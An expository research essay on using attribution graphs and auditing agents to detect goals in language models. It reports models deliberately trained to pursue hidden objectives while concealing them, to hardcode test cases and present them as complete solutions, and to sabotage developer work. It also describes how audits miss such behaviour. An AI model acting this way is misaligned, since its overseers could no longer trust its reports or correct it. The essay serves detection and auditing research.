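On one definition, a goal is an internal state that represents a future outcome and affects the steps leading to it. Haiku has such states when it writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. So a single graph can reveal a goal in this sense, but the goal in this example lasts for only one line of verse.

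A developer who asks about a model's goals is usually asking about a lasting tendency to bring about some outcome by whatever means are available. That tendency might come from one internal state, or from many separate habits that happen to have similar results. If the coding model has one habit for summaries and another for emails, tracing the first would not help predict the second.

Researchers disagree about whether either picture suits current models. Two posts Anthropic published in February 2026 show the range of views. *The Persona Selection Model* discusses the idea that Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI is writing. If so, a goal might belong to the character, and a prompt that evoked a different character might evoke different goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* asks whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical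 actions that serve no goal. If the coding model's edit was nonsensical in this way, no goal explains it, but an agent told to find one might still write a plausible account.

### Circuits that hold for every prompt

Researchers could avoid collecting graphs prompt by prompt if they could read the connections between features directly. Part of each connection is the same on every prompt. When feature s writes to the residual stream and a later feature t reads from it without attention moving the information, the strength of the connection is

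V(s→t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · (the vector with which t reads).

Ameisen and colleagues call connections of this kind global weights. With a complete and readable set of these weights, an analyst could look up every feature that feeds into a feature for hiding information, including those that were inactive on the prompts traced so far.

The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost any two of them have some connection. Two features can be strongly connected but never active on the same text, and then the connection has no effect on what the model does. In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

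To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the average activation of its source, giving more weight to the occasions when the target is more active:

T(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)],

where E is the average over a large sample of text. An invented example shows what this does to four connections into a "say a game name" feature.

| Source feature | Weight V | Weighted average activation of the source | Filtered weight T |
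|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Tax forms | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Informal writing | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 |
| User doesn't want a game | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The filter correctly removes the connection from "tax forms", which is never active together with the target. But "informal writing" now seems almost as important as "board games", although its weight is tiny. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so the filtered weights depend heavily on which features tend to occur together. The filter also removes "user doesn't want a game", because that feature suppresses the target so strongly that the two are never active together. In the coding model, the filter could likewise remove a feature that normally stops the model from hiding its edits.

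The researchers found global weights easiest to interpret when they restricted them to a narrow subject. For addition, they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the remaining connections made sense. They also had some success with Haiku's "harmful request" features, which receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. In general, though, they found global connections hard to understand, partly because these weights leave out everything that passes through attention. Nobody can list all the situations in which a model might hide something, so researchers can't restrict the weights for concealment as neatly as for addition.

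### From one prompt to a family of prompts

Tracing many related prompts is more practical, but it takes more effort than the published examples suggest. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that the cases they published are successes. If an agent traced 40 of the coding model's conversations with the same success rate, about ten graphs would be informative. Those ten conversations might also be unrepresentative, since they would be the ones whose computation the method captures well.

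*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) extends the probe-prompting work of 2025. Its pipeline records where each feature in a graph is active on four or five short prompts about related concepts, then uses fixed rules to name and group the features based on those records. A feature that is most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt might only detect that word. If it also peaks on "the" and "as" in other prompts, always just before the word "capital", the pipeline groups it under "say capital".

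For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the pipeline put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. If only the grouped features count as explained, the graph has a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A version of the same graph that people annotated scores 0.70 and 0.30, but it contains only 21 features, so the pipeline's higher scores on this single graph are unsurprising.

The experiments that test whether the groups work on other prompts are more informative. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one entity, such as Indiana, and amplified those for another, such as Minnesota. They counted a test as a success if the model's continuation contained the start of the second entity's answer. They let attention change during these tests.

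| Subject | Pairs tested | Success with the pipeline's groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The groups did far better than random features in every subject, although the researchers had developed the pipeline only on state capitals. But for each pair, they tried seven combinations of groups for the city, state and capital (or their equivalents), searched for a strength that worked, and kept the best result. They searched similarly with the random features, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates don't measure how often a single prediction made in advance would be correct. Some combinations also directly amplified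 the features for the target answer, which could change the output without involving the model's usual two-step route.

These results support a claim about the mechanism behind answers to simple factual questions, though the success rate depends heavily on the subject. Birardi and Paulo tested only facts that take two steps to recall, and they don't claim to have fully identified the mechanism. An equivalent study of the coding model would need many pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user would object to an edit. It would then have to cover emails and research as well as code, because the features might be different there.

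### A model with a planted goal

The best case for using graphs to study goals comes from a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a hidden goal for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues summarise how the model acquired this goal and then trace the goal's effects.

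The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed the biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on only some of the biases, but it also became more likely to act on the others and on new biases that researchers described in the prompt. This is the main evidence that it had acquired a general aim instead of separate habits. The training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

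Teams who didn't know the goal then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. People can therefore uncover a hidden goal at least sometimes, but the result covers whole investigations and doesn't isolate what attribution graphs contributed.

For their graphs, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the model. The transcoder's training text included the invented documents but no conversations. One feature clearly represented the biases of reward models, and in ordinary text it was active almost only in passages about the study or the biases. In conversations it was active all the time. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers presented in the format of a conversation with an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one,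 a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five more features seemed related to the biases. They were active on 19% to 100% of the conversations and on at most 3% of the same texts without the format.

The researchers then traced three biased answers and suppressed these features.

| Request | Biased behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adding a rhyme about the task | about 48% | about 12% |
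| A list of top law schools | Advising the user to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| A list of top law schools | Encouraging the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| The best soup ingredient, in one word | Answering "chocolate" | "chocolate" | "vegetables" |

In the first two graphs, features for the conversation format activated the bias features, which combined with features for the topic, such as poetry or law, to produce the additions. In the chocolate graph, however, the path through the bias features was weak, and stronger paths led straight from general cooking features to "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that directly rewarding chocolate during training created a fixed habit alongside the general aim.

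### What the graphs added once the goal was known

Lindsey and colleagues knew the model's goal beforehand, so they did not test whether graphs could have revealed it. The graphs added details that would have been hard to get from the model's answers. They linked the biases to the assistant's role in general and, in the soup example, separated a habit from the wider aim. The interventions showed that the bias features affected the answers on these prompts. The evidence that the aim extended to untrained biases still came from the model's behaviour.

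Knowing the goal also made the features easier to recognise. The passages that most activated the five additional features were less interpretable than those for the main one. An agent that relied on such passages might have given these features vague labels and not investigated them further. Anthropic later described a replication of the hidden-goal model in which researchers again found a relevant feature. They said they were unsure whether finding it would have helped a team uncover the goal, because they had not run an auditing game.

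The invented documents may also have made this case unusually easy. They described the biases explicitly, and the transcoder learned from the same documents, so its having a feature for the biases is not surprising. If a coding model learned to hide its edits because users gave higher ratings to tidy summaries, no document would need to describe that aim, and the transcoder might represent it only as scattered features for users, ratings and tests.

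The constant activity of the bias features is still a promising lead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for a model's most ingrained traits among the features tied to the conversation format. Researchers could test this by giving auditors the features that are active in nearly every conversation, with no information about the goal, and seeing whether they pick out the right ones.

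### How often auditing agents succeed

Auditing agents, AI systems that investigate a model for hidden aims or behaviours, let researchers repeat the game many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools identified the goal of the same hidden-goal model in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If the attempts had been independent and the combining step had selected a right answer whenever there was one, four agents would have reached 43% (1 − 0.87⁴), so either the agents tended to fail together or the combining step missed some right answers.

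Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were both important to these successes. However, the researchers had used this model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on other models. It also tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

*AuditBench* covers a much wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two methods for teaching the behaviour with two for training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so a success doesn't mean that its leading guess was correct.

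| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Plus having the model write the user's turns, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plus choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. The tools that did, which included sparse autoencoders but not attribution graphs, helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. Access to internal tools raised their average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered the rate by more than three percentage points for models with the stronger training. If real models resemble those with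 the stronger training, tools that worked on the hidden-goal model may not help.

The agent sometimes failed to make use of relevant features from the sparse autoencoder. One of the 14 behaviours is close to that of the coding model. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that works only for the test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The autoencoder revealed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the behaviour. In other cases the features did help. With one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it.

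All these models have planted behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to make predictions about a model from a transcript of its behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. Anthropic chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but agents with a tool did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools did sometimes supply useful information. For example, a natural language autoencoder helped an agent work out that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error.

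Companies already use auditing agents before they release models. In 2025, an Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations found behaviours that the company described in the Claude 4 system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the company's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to conceal it. A researcher then had to distinguish them from two harmless models by their behaviour in about 2,100 conversations generated by an auditing agent, without using attribution graphs.

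The researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours, but the agent's overall scores and report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations. It lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed milder problems. An agent that summarises a thousand attribution graphs could lose evidence in the same way, even if it reads each graph correctly.

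### An aim that rarely shows

Even perfect graphs may miss an aim that affects few prompts. Suppose an aim is at work on 0.1% of prompts, and researchers trace 500 prompts chosen at random. Each prompt has a 99.9% chance of not involving the aim, so the chance that all 500 miss it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

If the graphs give insight only a quarter of the time, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated for theirs, the chance that a random prompt reveals the aim falls from 0.1% to 0.025%. This assumes the graphs work equally well on prompts that could reveal the aim and on other prompts.

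| Graphs | Chance that 500 prompts miss the aim | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Always reveal the aim when it is at work | 61% | about 3,000 |
| Reveal it a quarter of the time | 88% | about 12,000 |

A developer who finds nothing should therefore become only slightly more confident that the model has no such aim. If the developer initially put the chance at 10%, 500 clean results from perfect graphs would lower it to about 6%, and 500 from the weaker graphs to about 9%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude that finding no problems using their methods would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

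Choosing prompts well can make a search much more efficient. If auditors can construct situations in which the aim is active 5% of the time, 60 such situations give about the same chance of finding it as 3,000 random prompts. Auditing agents are good at constructing these situations when given a rough idea of what to look for. In the sabotage study, the agent found clear examples even for models that had committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of a sample of users' coding tasks. But it started from a list of about 700 situations, and an aim that nobody had imagined might not appear in any of them.

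Evidence from inside the model could also help if a goal is detectable there even when it isn't affecting the answer. The main bias feature in the hidden-goal model was active in all 100 test conversations, though few of them would have made chocolate or voting relevant. The calculation above would not apply to such a feature. Pruning would probably remove it from an attribution graph, so auditors would do better to list all the active features. They would still need to recognise the important one, and if a goal becomes active only in rare situations, they would find no sign of it in other prompts.

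### How to test claims about goals

Researchers could test whether graphs support claims about a model's goals by training models to behave the same way for different reasons. They would train one set of models to hide whatever users might object to. A second set would learn separate habits that produce the same behaviour in a few familiar situations, such as leaving edited tests out of summaries. A third set would be trained to do neither. The first two sets should behave alike in the familiar situations.

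Agents would then investigate the models without knowing which was which. Some would have attribution graphs and transcripts, others only transcripts, and others transcripts with graphs from the wrong model. Before any further tests, each agent would estimate how likely the model was to hide something in 20 new kinds of situation, including emails and research reports. If the agents with the right graphs predicted better than the rest, the graphs would have helped to distinguish an aim from a set of habits. If they did better only on new versions of familiar situations, the graphs would support claims about the model's mechanisms but not about its aims.

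The number of models matters more than the number of prompts per model, because each model is a separate test of whether the agents understand its aim. *AuditBench* has 56 models. Suppose agents with graphs judged 80% of them correctly and agents with transcripts judged 60%. Chance would typically shift that 20-point gap by about eight points, so a benefit of that size would probably be detectable, but one of five points would not.

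To test claims that a model has no other aim, researchers should plant a second aim in some models, one that is active on 1% or 0.1% of prompts. After finding the first aim, the agents would estimate the chance that another remained. An agent that was 95% sure no other aim remained should be wrong about one time in twenty. If it was wrong half the time, developers would know to ignore its reassurances, even if it was good at finding the first aim. Some aims should arise from flawed rewards alone, without documents that describe them, so that the dictionary has no ready-made description to learn from.
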